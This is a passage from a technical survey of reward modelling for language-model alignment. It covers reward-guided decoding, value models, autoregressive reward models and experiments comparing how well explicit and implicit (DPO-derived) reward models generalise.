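Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring response and has no setting for $\beta$. To approximate the optimal policy for a particular $\beta$, one can draw $n$ responses from the reference model, give each a weight of $e^{r/\beta}$ and pick one at random in proportion to the weights. Sampling from the reference model already accounts for the reference probability in the formula, so the weights only need to include the other factor, $e^{r/\beta}$. As $n$ grows, the distribution of the selected response approaches the optimal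 policy.

Suppose three draws in the example produce A, A and B. With $\beta=1$, the weights are 1, 1 and 2.7, so resampling returns B 58% of the time, while best-of-3 would always return B. With $\beta=0.1$, B's weight is about 22,000 and the two methods are practically the same. Resampling takes as much compute as best-of-n, and both can return only text that the policy has sampled.

*Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) reduced the computation required by using a smaller model to draft candidates. On reasoning benchmarks, this method was more accurate than resampling from the small model alone and cut total response time by up to 28%. In some settings, it was also more accurate than resampling from the large model.

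### Guiding each token

Reward-guided decoding uses scores while the policy is still writing. At each position, the policy computes its next-token probabilities. The reward model scores the text so far with each candidate token $v$ appended, and the system combines the two:

$$\text{score}(v) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x, y_{<t}) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,r_\phi(x, y_{<t}v).$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The system either takes the token with the highest combined score or converts the scores into probabilities and samples from them. The sum now covers only one token, so it is easy to compute. The ARGS method (Khanov et al., 2024) does this with an ordinary reward model.

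For a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000, scoring every possible token at each step takes 50 million reward-model calls. Scoring only the policy's ten most likely tokens takes 5,000 calls, but it rules out every other token, even one that would improve the answer. If each call reprocesses the whole response so far, the reward model processes about 1.25 million response tokens in total with ten candidates and 12.5 billion with the full vocabulary.

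A small reward model makes this practical. Rashid and colleagues estimated that scoring ten candidates per position adds 4.3 times the policy's own computation when the policy is GPT-2 Large and the reward model is DeBERTa-v3-large. It adds only 0.47 times when the policy is Llama 2 7B, which is about 20 times the size of that reward model. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the policy's computation. They assumed that each call processes one new token, so a reward model that rereads the response would need much more computation.

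### Why complete-response scores fail on prefixes

Token guidance applies the reward model to unfinished text, which is usually absent from its training data. The Bradley-Terry loss contains only the scores of complete responses, so prefix scores don't affect it. Rashid and colleagues prove this and give the extreme example of a reward model that scores every prefix zero and every complete response correctly. This model fits the human comparisons perfectly, but guidance with it changes nothing until the last token.

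A real reward model will give prefixes some other score, perhaps by treating them as complete answers that stop too early. An answer that states a mistaken view and then corrects it could therefore score badly before the correction.

*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ARGS on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with 100 general instructions and 100 harmful requests. A separate reward model scored the results. ARGS lowered the average score on the general instructions from 1.81 to −9.57, but raised it on the harmful requests from −6.47 to −3.51. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) observed that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses got longer.

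### Value models

Value models do score prefixes, and the right kind of value turns scoring into exact generation. For a prefix $p$, define

$$V(p) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,p)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

where the average is over complete responses that the reference model could write from $p$. Under the optimal policy, all responses beginning with $p$ have a total probability of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid x)\,e^{V(p)/\beta}/Z(x)$. Dividing the total for $p$ followed by token $v$ by the total for $p$ gives the optimal next-token probability:

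$$\pi^*(v\mid x,p) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,p)\;e^{(V(pv)-V(p))/\beta}.$$

$V$ equals the reward for a finished response and $\beta\log Z(x)$ for an empty one. A perfect value model would therefore let us sample from the optimal policy one token at a time. The difficult sum remains, but the value model now has to learn to estimate it.

Many methods estimate a simpler quantity. Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues) uses the average reward of the reference model's continuations. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the reward of the best possible continuation. In the paper's example, the reference model is equally likely to continue one prefix to a response worth 6 or to one worth −6, and always continues another prefix to a response worth 4. Scoring by the average ranks the second prefix higher, 4 to 0, while scoring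 by the best continuation ranks the first higher, 6 to 4.

The value that matches the KL-regularised objective depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the first prefix has a value of 5.3, which is higher than the second's. With $\beta=10$, its value is only 1.7. Rashid and colleagues argue that the value shouldn't depend on the reference model, because guidance is meant to improve that model. Their argument makes sense if guidance is strong enough to reach the good ending, but at $\beta=10$ the guided policy would still write the response with a reward of −6 about 23% of the time after starting down the first path.

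#### Learning values from finished responses

The easiest training data to obtain come from responses that already have a score or a preference label. Rashid and colleagues (2024) treated every prefix of a preferred response as preferred to the matching prefix of the rejected one. This trains the reward model to score prefixes, but the scores depend on which continuations happen to be in the data. A promising opening can get a low score because most of the recorded responses that start with it end badly.

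Hu and colleagues trained value models on the final scores of complete responses. In one version, the predicted value of every prefix had to match the final score. In the other, only the average over all prefixes had to match, so the values could vary within a response. On Qwen3-1.7B, the first version raised the average score on general instructions from 1.81 to 3.13, and the second to 5.53. On harmful requests, the average score rose from −6.47 to 12.99 with the first version and to 16.25 with the second.

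Some of the advantage over ARGS may come from better training scores, because the value models learned from an 8-billion-parameter reward model and ARGS used a 1.7-billion-parameter one. The evaluator was a separate model from the same Skywork family as both reward models, so it could share some of their errors. The second version doesn't require any single prefix's value to equal its expected reward, so its success shows that the values are useful for guidance, but not that they are accurate forecasts.

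Guidance creates a further problem for a value model trained on the reference model's samples, because the guided policy produces prefixes that those samples seldom contained. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) addresses this by repeatedly generating text with guidance and retraining the value model on it. With GPT-4 as the judge, the method's responses beat the unguided policy's in 77.52% of multi-turn dialogue comparisons.

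#### Why PPO starts its value model from the reward model

PPO's value model, which is used to estimate whether a token improved the policy's expected reward, often starts as a copy of the reward model, as in Ouyang and colleagues' pipeline. The two models have the same structure, and ideally they give a finished response the same score, apart from any KL penalty included in the reward. The copy already contains information about what people prefer, so it mainly has to learn to predict the reward from a partial response, whereas an ordinary language model would have to learn the preferences too.

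The copy starts with the reward model's unreliable prefix scores, but PPO keeps training it on the current policy's responses, so those scores can become more accurate and adjust as the policy changes. But starting from a reward model may not be the best choice. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) found that, using mean values, value models learned from reward data were 64.5% accurate and those learned from preference data were 67.9% accurate.

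### Reward models that are token distributions

Some reward models have an output layer that scores every possible next token at once. FaRMA, the best-continuation model from Rashid and colleagues' 2025 paper, has the architecture of a language model, but its outputs are values instead of probabilities. It needs one call per position, or 500 for a 500-token answer. On a summarisation task, it took 2.99 seconds per summary, compared with 19.4 seconds for earlier guided methods.

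An autoregressive reward model goes further and outputs an actual probability distribution. Xu and colleagues define its reward for a complete response as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_r$ is a trainable language model. They train it to give preferred responses higher rewards than rejected ones. The loss is the DPO loss without the reference model's probabilities. To generate text, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each token and rescale them to sum to one:

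$$\tilde\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

This form doesn't restrict which preferences the model can express, because any reward is equivalent to the logarithm of probabilities proportional to $e^r$. In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, multiplying those probabilities (0.090, 0.245 and 0.665) by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives exactly the optimal policy.

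The result is exact there because each response is a single choice. With longer responses, rescaling at every token can produce a different distribution. Suppose a response starts with token a or b, and both models give each a probability of 50%. After a, the reference model nearly always writes an ending that $\pi_r$ gives a probability of only 10%. After b, both models agree on the ending. The optimal policy with $\beta=1$ would start with b about 91% of the time, but token-by-token guidance starts with each half the time, because the first token's scores don't reflect the bad ending likely to follow a. Xu and colleagues' theorem is about which rewards the model can represent, so it doesn't guarantee that this sampling rule reaches the optimum.

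An autoregressive reward model already has the form of a policy, since one could sample text from $\pi_r$ alone. Xu and colleagues start it from a fine-tuned policy, so its scores probably still favour text that was likely before preference training. It is a reward model in the sense that it is trained only to rank responses. Razin and colleagues' experiment with Hamiltonian cycles showed that a language model can rank responses well without being able to write good ones. In Xu and colleagues' system, the reference model helps keep the text fluent while $\pi_r$ changes which tokens are most likely.

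This division of work also lets the two models differ in size if they share a vocabulary. Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to guide a 70-billion-parameter policy, and recovered more than 70% of the improvement in win rate that DPO training gave the larger model. They also combined separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, with weights that can change for each request. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) each use a single autoregressive reward model for the same purpose.

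### Guided decoding compared with training

Reinforcement learning stores the reward model's influence in the policy's weights, so the policy can generate text without the reward model once training ends. Changing the reward or $\beta$ usually takes another training run, while a system that uses the reward model to guide generation can change them immediately.

| Method, for one 500-token answer | Tokens the policy generates | Calls to the scoring model |
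|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 8,000 | 16 |
| Token guidance over the whole vocabulary | 500 | 50,000,000 |
| Token guidance over the ten likeliest tokens | 500 | 5,000 |
| Guidance that scores all tokens in one call | 500 | 500 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 500 | 0 |

A policy can also learn to imitate resampling. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the policy's probabilities over a small set of candidates by exponentiated rewards and trains the policy to match the result. With a 410-million-parameter model, this method ranked 56.0% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. Both figures are close to chance, and the test used only the two recorded responses for each prompt, so it is weak evidence of how well the policy writes.

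In 2025, Rashid and colleagues compared guided and trained policies on summarisation, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and on dialogue, using a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A separate reward model scored the outputs.

| Method | Summarisation reward | Minutes for 100 summaries | Dialogue reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.98 | 2 | 1.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 1.15 | 29 | 1.24 |
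| ARGS | 1.46 | 32 | 1.41 |
| FaRMA | 2.05 | 5 | 1.80 |
| DPO | 2.08 | 2 | 1.73 |
| PPO | 2.05 | 2 | 1.92 |

FaRMA matched the trained policies on summarisation and scored between them on dialogue, but it took more than twice as long to generate text. The tests used 100 summaries and 50 dialogues, with standard errors of up to 0.22, so the differences between FaRMA, DPO and PPO are too small to rank them. Using a reward model half the policy's size reduced FaRMA's dialogue score to 1.41.

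Xu and colleagues' system also performed about as well as a policy trained with DPO in their 2024 tests. GPT-4 preferred the system's responses in 48.0% of comparisons and DPO's in 45.1%. The system took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, compared with 130.5 seconds for Transfer-Q, which evaluates each candidate token by first generating a short continuation.

Best-of-n sampling can beat both token guidance and training when there is plenty of compute for generating text. In the 2024 tests by Rashid and colleagues, best-of-10 had an average reward of 1.15 on general instructions, compared with 0.21 for their token-guidance method and −0.57 for DPO. When GPT-4 compared best-of-10 with the guided method, it chose best-of-10 52% of the time and the guided method 29%. On summarisation, however, the guided method and PPO had slightly higher average rewards than best-of-10.

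Guidance at every token may be unnecessary. Hu and colleagues used their value model only where the policy was uncertain about the next token. They report that steering 20% of tokens was enough for Qwen3 base models to match or beat versions with extensive further training. Combined with best-of-n, the method reached the same quality with between a third and a sixth as many runs of the policy. If the result holds more widely, guidance is a more practical substitute for training. However, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still describes fine-tuning on a reward as the standard baseline.

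Reinforcement learning and guided search can also work together. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with PPO on mathematics. With 32 attempts per problem, the original model was more likely than the trained one to produce at least one correct answer, possibly because training had made the answers less varied. Guiding the trained model with a value model improved its results more than voting among its answers did.

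## Scoring responses with a policy's own probabilities

Every policy has an implicit reward, so a developer who has trained one with DPO can also use it to score responses, without training a second model. To find out what this saving costs in accuracy, researchers train an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same language model, on the same comparisons and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The two then differ only in how they compute the score:

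$$r_{\mathrm{EX}}(x,y)=\langle \mathbf{u},\mathbf{h}_{x,y}\rangle, \qquad r_{\mathrm{IM}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product of the explicit model's output layer and the hidden representation, so the explicit score depends on one list of numbers that represents the whole text. The implicit score is a sum with one term per token, and each term measures how much more probable training has made that exact token. If two responses start with the same hundred tokens, those tokens add the same amount to both implicit scores, so only the later tokens affect the comparison.

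The usual measure of a scorer is its accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%.

### Early comparisons

RewardBench, an early benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety comparisons, tested DPO-trained policies as reward models alongside other reward models. Razin and colleagues cite its results and Swamy and colleagues' comparison of scorers as earlier evidence that implicit reward models generalise worse than explicit ones. A benchmark of published models can't show why, because those models also differ in size, training data and starting checkpoint.

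Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, each on one of three preference datasets. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets covering dialogue, question answering and summarisation. The explicit model was more accurate in 52.4% of the experiments on held-out pairs, which is no real advantage, and in 95.2% of those on the other datasets. They put the implicit models' drop in accuracy at 3% on average and 7% at most.

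They also changed the prompts and the responses separately, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained the scorers on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat comparisons, but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit model was more accurate in both tests.

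Lin and colleagues trained the explicit models for one pass over the data and the implicit models for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. They chose these settings on UltraFeedback and reused them for the other datasets, so part of the gap could come from settings that suited one kind of scorer better.

The difference in accuracy also affected a policy trained on the scores. Lin and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B with DPO, then ran two more rounds in which a scorer labelled the policy's fresh responses to new prompts. They measured the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following benchmark. The win rate was 10.1% after the first DPO training. The two additional rounds raised it to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one, although both scorers had learned from the same preference comparisons. This is only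 one experiment with one small policy, but it tests the use for which developers most need a scorer.

### Whether an implicit reward model must learn to write

Lin and colleagues mention a possible reason proposed by others. DPO trains a model to write preferred responses, which may be harder than telling them apart from rejected ones. If the implicit model has to learn to write preferred responses before it can recognize them, its scores should be worst where the generation-verification gap is large.

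Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to. Let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of correct responses to a prompt. They call a scorer a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct response scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. To build a policy whose implicit reward does this, take the reference model, multiply the probability of each correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale:

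$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\times\begin{cases} e^{\delta/\beta} & \text{if } y\in\mathcal{C}(x),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the closed-form optimum for a reward of $\delta$ for correct responses and zero for incorrect ones. The implicit reward is $\delta-\beta\log Z(x)$ for the correct responses and $-\beta\log Z(x)$ for the others, so the margin is exactly $\delta$ and the ranking is perfect. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than one, the policy's total probability of writing a correct response satisfies

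$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x)\;\le\; e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x).$$

Suppose the task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle in a network, and the reference model's chance of writing a correct answer halves with each point added. With 100 points, the chance is about $8\times10^{-31}$. For $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the policy above multiplies this chance by at most 22,000, which brings it to at most about $2\times10^{-26}$. The policy's implicit reward ranks all answers correctly, even though the policy would almost never write a correct one.

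Razin and colleagues generalize this by calling a policy an efficient generator if its chance of a correct response shrinks no faster than polynomially with prompt length. Multiplying that chance by a constant can't make an inefficient generator efficient. So if the reference model is an inefficient generator, an implicit reward model can verify perfectly and still be inefficient too. The constant can be enormous when $\beta$ is small, such as $e^{100}$ when $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.01$. However, accuracy only requires ranking responses in the right order, so any positive margin is enough.

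The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training produces one. The earlier Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is evidence that training can, because the implicit model learned to rank unseen pairs but couldn't write a correct cycle, even for the networks in its training data. The rejected responses, like the preferred ones, were orderings of the network's points, so a scorer couldn't succeed by checking the format. Results were similar with other learning rates and values of $\beta$ between 0.005 and 0.1.

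This experiment used a synthetic task and a small model, so it doesn't prove that needing to generate responses never matters. It does show that an implicit model can score responses well without needing to generate them, so the gap on ordinary text remains unexplained.

### How one training step changes each score

Razin and colleagues looked for the cause in how training on one pair affects the scores of other responses. Let $(x,y^+,y^-)$ be the training pair and $\bar y$ a response to some prompt $\bar x$ outside the training data. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that training changes only the output layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed.

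For the explicit model, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta g\,(\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+}-\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-})$ to $\mathbf{u}$, where $g=\sigma\big(r(x,y^-)-r(x,y^+)\big)$ is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The score of the other response therefore changes by

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{EX}}(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\,\big\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y},\;\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+}-\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}\big\rangle.$$

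A response's score rises if its hidden representation is more closely aligned with the preferred response's than with the rejected one's. The formula doesn't include the words themselves. Hidden representations tend to encode meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response should rise even if the two share no words.

The implicit model's change compares every position in $\bar y$ with every position in both training responses:

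$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{IM}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx\eta g\beta^2\Big(\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^+)\big\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+_{<l}}\big\rangle-\sum_{k,l}\rho_{k,l}(y^-)\big\langle\mathbf{h}_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\mathbf{h}_{x,y^-_{<l}}\big\rangle\Big).$$

The inner products measure how similar the contexts are, meaning the text before token $k$ of one response and before token $l$ of the other. The coefficient $\rho$, which lies between −2 and 2, brings in the tokens. Writing $v$ for either training response, it is

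$$\rho_{k,l}(v)=\mathbb{1}[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi_\theta(v_l\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\big\langle\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k}),\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,v_{<l})\big\rangle.$$

The first term is one if the two tokens are identical and zero if they aren't. The next two are the probabilities of each token in the other's context, and the last measures how much the two next-token distributions agree. When the tokens match, the coefficient is always positive, so similar contexts raise the score just as in the explicit model. When the tokens differ, the coefficient is often negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms.

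For example, suppose a model can answer a question with one of four tokens, "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". For the explicit model, let the hidden representations of the four answers be (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.9), so that words with similar meanings are close together. The first training step changes the scores as follows, leaving out the constants that multiply each column.

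| Answer | In the training pair? | Change in explicit score | Change in implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Preferred | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Sure | No | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| No | Rejected | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Nope | No | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The explicit model now also ranks "Sure" above "Nope". The implicit model has lowered both scores by the same amount, so they are still tied. Probabilities must sum to one, so making "Yes" more likely takes probability from other answers, and "Sure" and "Nope" lose the same proportion.

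When responses are longer, a paraphrase of the preferred response can score below a reworded rejected response instead of tying with it. The contexts within the paraphrase usually resemble the preferred response's contexts more than the rejected one's, so the negative coefficients from the preferred response carry more weight.

### A theorem on unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues generalize the tie in this example. They still assume fixed hidden representations, and also assume that every training response is one token long, that both kinds of scorer can fit the training data perfectly, and that the learning rate is small enough. They then test the scorers on pairs of one-token responses that never appeared in training.

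Under these conditions, both scorers reach perfect accuracy on the training data, but the implicit model stays at exactly 50% on the new tokens however long training lasts. If a token is never a training response, the gradient for its row of the unembedding matrix is zero and the row stays as it was. The difference between the implicit rewards of two such tokens is

$$\beta\,\big\langle\mathbf{U}_{y^+}(t)-\mathbf{U}_{y^-}(t),\,\mathbf{h}_x\big\rangle-\beta\,\big\langle\mathbf{U}_{y^+}(0)-\mathbf{U}_{y^-}(0),\,\mathbf{h}_x\big\rangle=0,$$

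where $\mathbf{U}_y(t)$ is the row for token $y$ after $t$ steps. Every new pair is a tie, which counts as half.

The explicit model can do better because it applies the same list of weights, $\mathbf{u}$, to all responses. With enough training, $\mathbf{u}$ turns towards the direction that separates the preferred training responses from the rejected ones with the widest margin. The model eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly, but it can still fail if the hidden representations of new responses are badly organised.

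These assumptions are far from normal practice, because real responses share many tokens with the training data and developers normally train the body as well as the output layer. According to Razin and colleagues, training the body adds terms to both equations, and these are hard to interpret because they depend on the architecture. The theorem also doesn't rule out generalisation to new prompts. Im and Li had already proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit model can handle unseen prompts well if the possible responses stay the same.

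The weakness comes from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own tokens, not from using probabilities in general. Razin and colleagues extended the analysis to a simple generative judge, which is given the prompt, the response and a question such as whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. This judge keeps the entire unembedding matrix, but it always scores the same token, so its score changes mainly with the hidden representations, as an explicit model's does. In their experiments, it was also more robust to rewording than the implicit model.

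### Tests on paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction in the agree-or-disagree experiment, where they trained all the weights. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. They trained scorers from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then replaced the responses with paraphrases.

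The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2% on both training prompts and new ones. The implicit models therefore ranked nearly every pair backwards, which the theorem for single tokens doesn't predict but the equation for longer responses allows. The training data contained only eight different responses, so a scorer could succeed by memorising their wording, and the experiment therefore shows the effect at its most extreme.

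The differences were smaller and more mixed on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained both scorers from six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the first set of experiments, they trained on UltraFeedback for general chat. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, and they used mathematics and code as new subjects. In the second set, they trained on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical solutions. They used different mathematics problems as the change of wording, and chat and code as new subjects.

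The table shows average accuracy and the average gap between the scores of two responses. Razin and colleagues divided each gap by the standard deviation of the model's scores because the scale of the scores is arbitrary.

| Training data | Test | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy | Explicit gap | Implicit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% | 1.01 | 0.81 |
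| Chat | Changed wording or language | 66.5% | 60.2% | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Chat | New subjects | 62.1% | 72.0% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| Mathematics | New subjects | 50.5% | 51.7% | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The mathematics experiments give the clearest support for the token-level explanation. The implicit models were as accurate as the explicit ones on held-out data from RewardMATH, but close to chance on mathematical solutions from another source. However, the explicit models trained on chat lost nearly nine points when the responses were paraphrased or translated.

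On new subjects, the implicit models trained on chat were almost ten points more accurate than the explicit ones. This advantage is about as large as the one explicit models had on chat, so explicit scores don't always generalise better. Razin and colleagues don't explain the result and leave open when implicit models have an advantage. The scorers trained on mathematics are not a second example, because the accuracy of both kinds was close to chance on chat and code.

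The advantage on new subjects seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding that explicit models were more accurate in 95.2% of tests on other datasets. But those datasets consisted of dialogue, question answering and summaries, and the main experiments left out code and reasoning. Both results can hold if moving between such datasets mostly changes how responses are written, while moving from chat to mathematics changes what makes one response better than another.

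The two papers also disagree on familiar chat data, where Lin and colleagues found no consistent difference and Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points. Razin and colleagues argue that even a held-out set from the same source resembles a reworded training set, because its responses have similar content but different tokens. This was also true of Lin and colleagues' held-out sets, so it can't explain the disagreement. The size of the gap probably depends on the models and training settings as well as the scoring formula.

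Razin and colleagues tested two further differences between the scorers and found that neither explained the gap in results. An implicit score uses hidden representations from the middle of the response, before the model has read the whole text, so the team trained explicit models on the representations at every token. An implicit score also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities, so the team trained implicit models without a reference model.

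The evidence favours using an explicit reward model to label a policy's new responses during training. Implicit scores are least reliable when the prompts stay within the subjects of the preference data but the policy's wording drifts, which is what usually happens during training.

### Evidence from 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what each user asks for. The benchmark has 1,097 instances, each with four responses in different styles and a set of prompts that each suit only one of the responses. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery suits a short, formal answer, while a request for material for a teenagers' safety workshop suits a long, casual one. A scorer therefore can't succeed by always favouring the same style.

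Two of the models in the benchmark, an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained policy, come from Tülu 3 8B. The reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the policy's implicit reward. It was ahead in all four areas, with leads ranging from five points on reasoning to nine on safety, and it was also better at picking the right response out of four. This agrees with the earlier findings, but the test isn't fully matched, because the two scorers may have learned from different comparisons despite sharing a base model. Language models also wrote all the prompts and responses that describe these preferences, so the results may not carry over to real users.

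In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited 26 published reward models by altering the prompts or responses in a set of chat comparisons and measuring how much each model's confidence fell. Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model assigns to the correct choice. Replacing words in the responses with synonyms significantly reduced confidence in 17 of the 21 explicit reward models, and translating the responses did so in 18. Zang and colleagues suggest that these models may rely more on matching words than on understanding meaning, the same fault that Razin and colleagues found in implicit models.

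Tülu 2 DPO 13B, a DPO-trained policy, showed no significant loss of confidence under either change, but SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, also trained with DPO, lost confidence under both. Two policies are too few to draw conclusions about DPO models in general, and no explicit model in the audit was trained to match either of them.

A model can also lose confidence without losing accuracy. An explicit model whose confidence falls from 95% to 75% still ranks the pair correctly, while a model that starts at 52% has little confidence to lose. The audit therefore doesn't overturn the accuracy comparisons, but it does show that adding an output layer doesn't guarantee against sensitivity to wording. Razin and colleagues' theorem already implied this, since its guarantee is conditional.

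### Reference models, length and score gaps

The inverse formula for the implicit reward includes the reference model used in training, so a published policy is hard to use as a scorer if its developers haven't released or identified the checkpoint from which DPO started. Scoring with an 8-billion-parameter policy also takes more computation than scoring with an explicit reward model of the same size, because a second 8-billion-parameter model has to process every response.

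Some training methods avoid the reference model. SimPO, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, uses the average log-probability per token as its reward, together with a target for the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\gamma$ is the target gap. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) cites an analysis in which $\gamma$ implicitly takes the reference model's place. But $\gamma$ is one number for all pairs, whereas a real reference model supplies a different correction for each. According to *$\xi$-DPO*, a large $\gamma$ suits pairs badly if their responses are nearly the same, because most of their tokens need little separation.

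Dividing the implicit reward by response length can reverse a ranking. Suppose DPO training raised the log-probability of a 500-token response by an average of 0.02 per token and that of a 50-token response by 0.10 per token. The log-ratios add up to 10 and 5, so the ordinary implicit reward is higher for the long response, but the per-token average is higher for the short one. Summing can therefore reward length by adding up many small gains, while averaging can obscure a long response's larger total gain.

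The safest choice is to score responses with the same formula used to train the policy, since neither summing nor averaging is right for every policy. The exact relation between policy and reward uses the sum, so averaging a DPO-trained policy's scores gives a different quantity from the one it was trained to fit. A policy trained with SimPO fits the average log-probability, so its scores should use that average without a reference model.

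In Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit models also separated responses' scores by 10% to 38% less than explicit models did, even on the tests where they were at least as accurate. Small score gaps can slow reinforcement learning, but they don't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

A reward model, whether implicit or explicit, may score complete responses accurately and still misjudge unfinished ones. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) examines implicit models trained on labels of whether a complete answer is correct. Training fits the log-ratio of the whole response to that label, but developers then use the log-ratios of prefixes to judge individual steps.

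## Step-level and label-free rewards taken from language models

An implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, so developers can use the terms separately to judge parts of a response. This helps with long chains of reasoning, where a single score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. Some researchers also take rewards from language models without collecting preference data.

### Logits as expected future reward

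Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the next state $s'$ is the same text with that token added. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the total future reward a policy can expect if it writes token $a$ in state $s$ and then continues optimally. A soft Q-value also includes a bonus for keeping choices random and, in RLHF, a charge for tokens that the reference model finds unlikely. The optimal policy is then

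$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta},\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

A language model computes its probabilities in the same way, by applying the softmax function to its scores for the possible tokens, called logits. Multiplying the logits by $\beta$ therefore gives Q-values that fit the formula for some token-level reward, good or bad. These Q-values aren't unique, because adding 5 to every logit at one position changes the Q-values without changing any probability.

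The reward for a single token comes from the Bellman equation, which splits a Q-value into what the token earns now and what the text will earn later:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)+V(s').$$

The value $V$ is zero once the response is complete. Taking the logarithm of the policy formula and substituting this expression for $Q$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

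A token's log-ratio is its reward plus the change in value the token causes. If the only reward comes at the end, the log-ratio of each earlier token measures how much that token raised or lowered the value.

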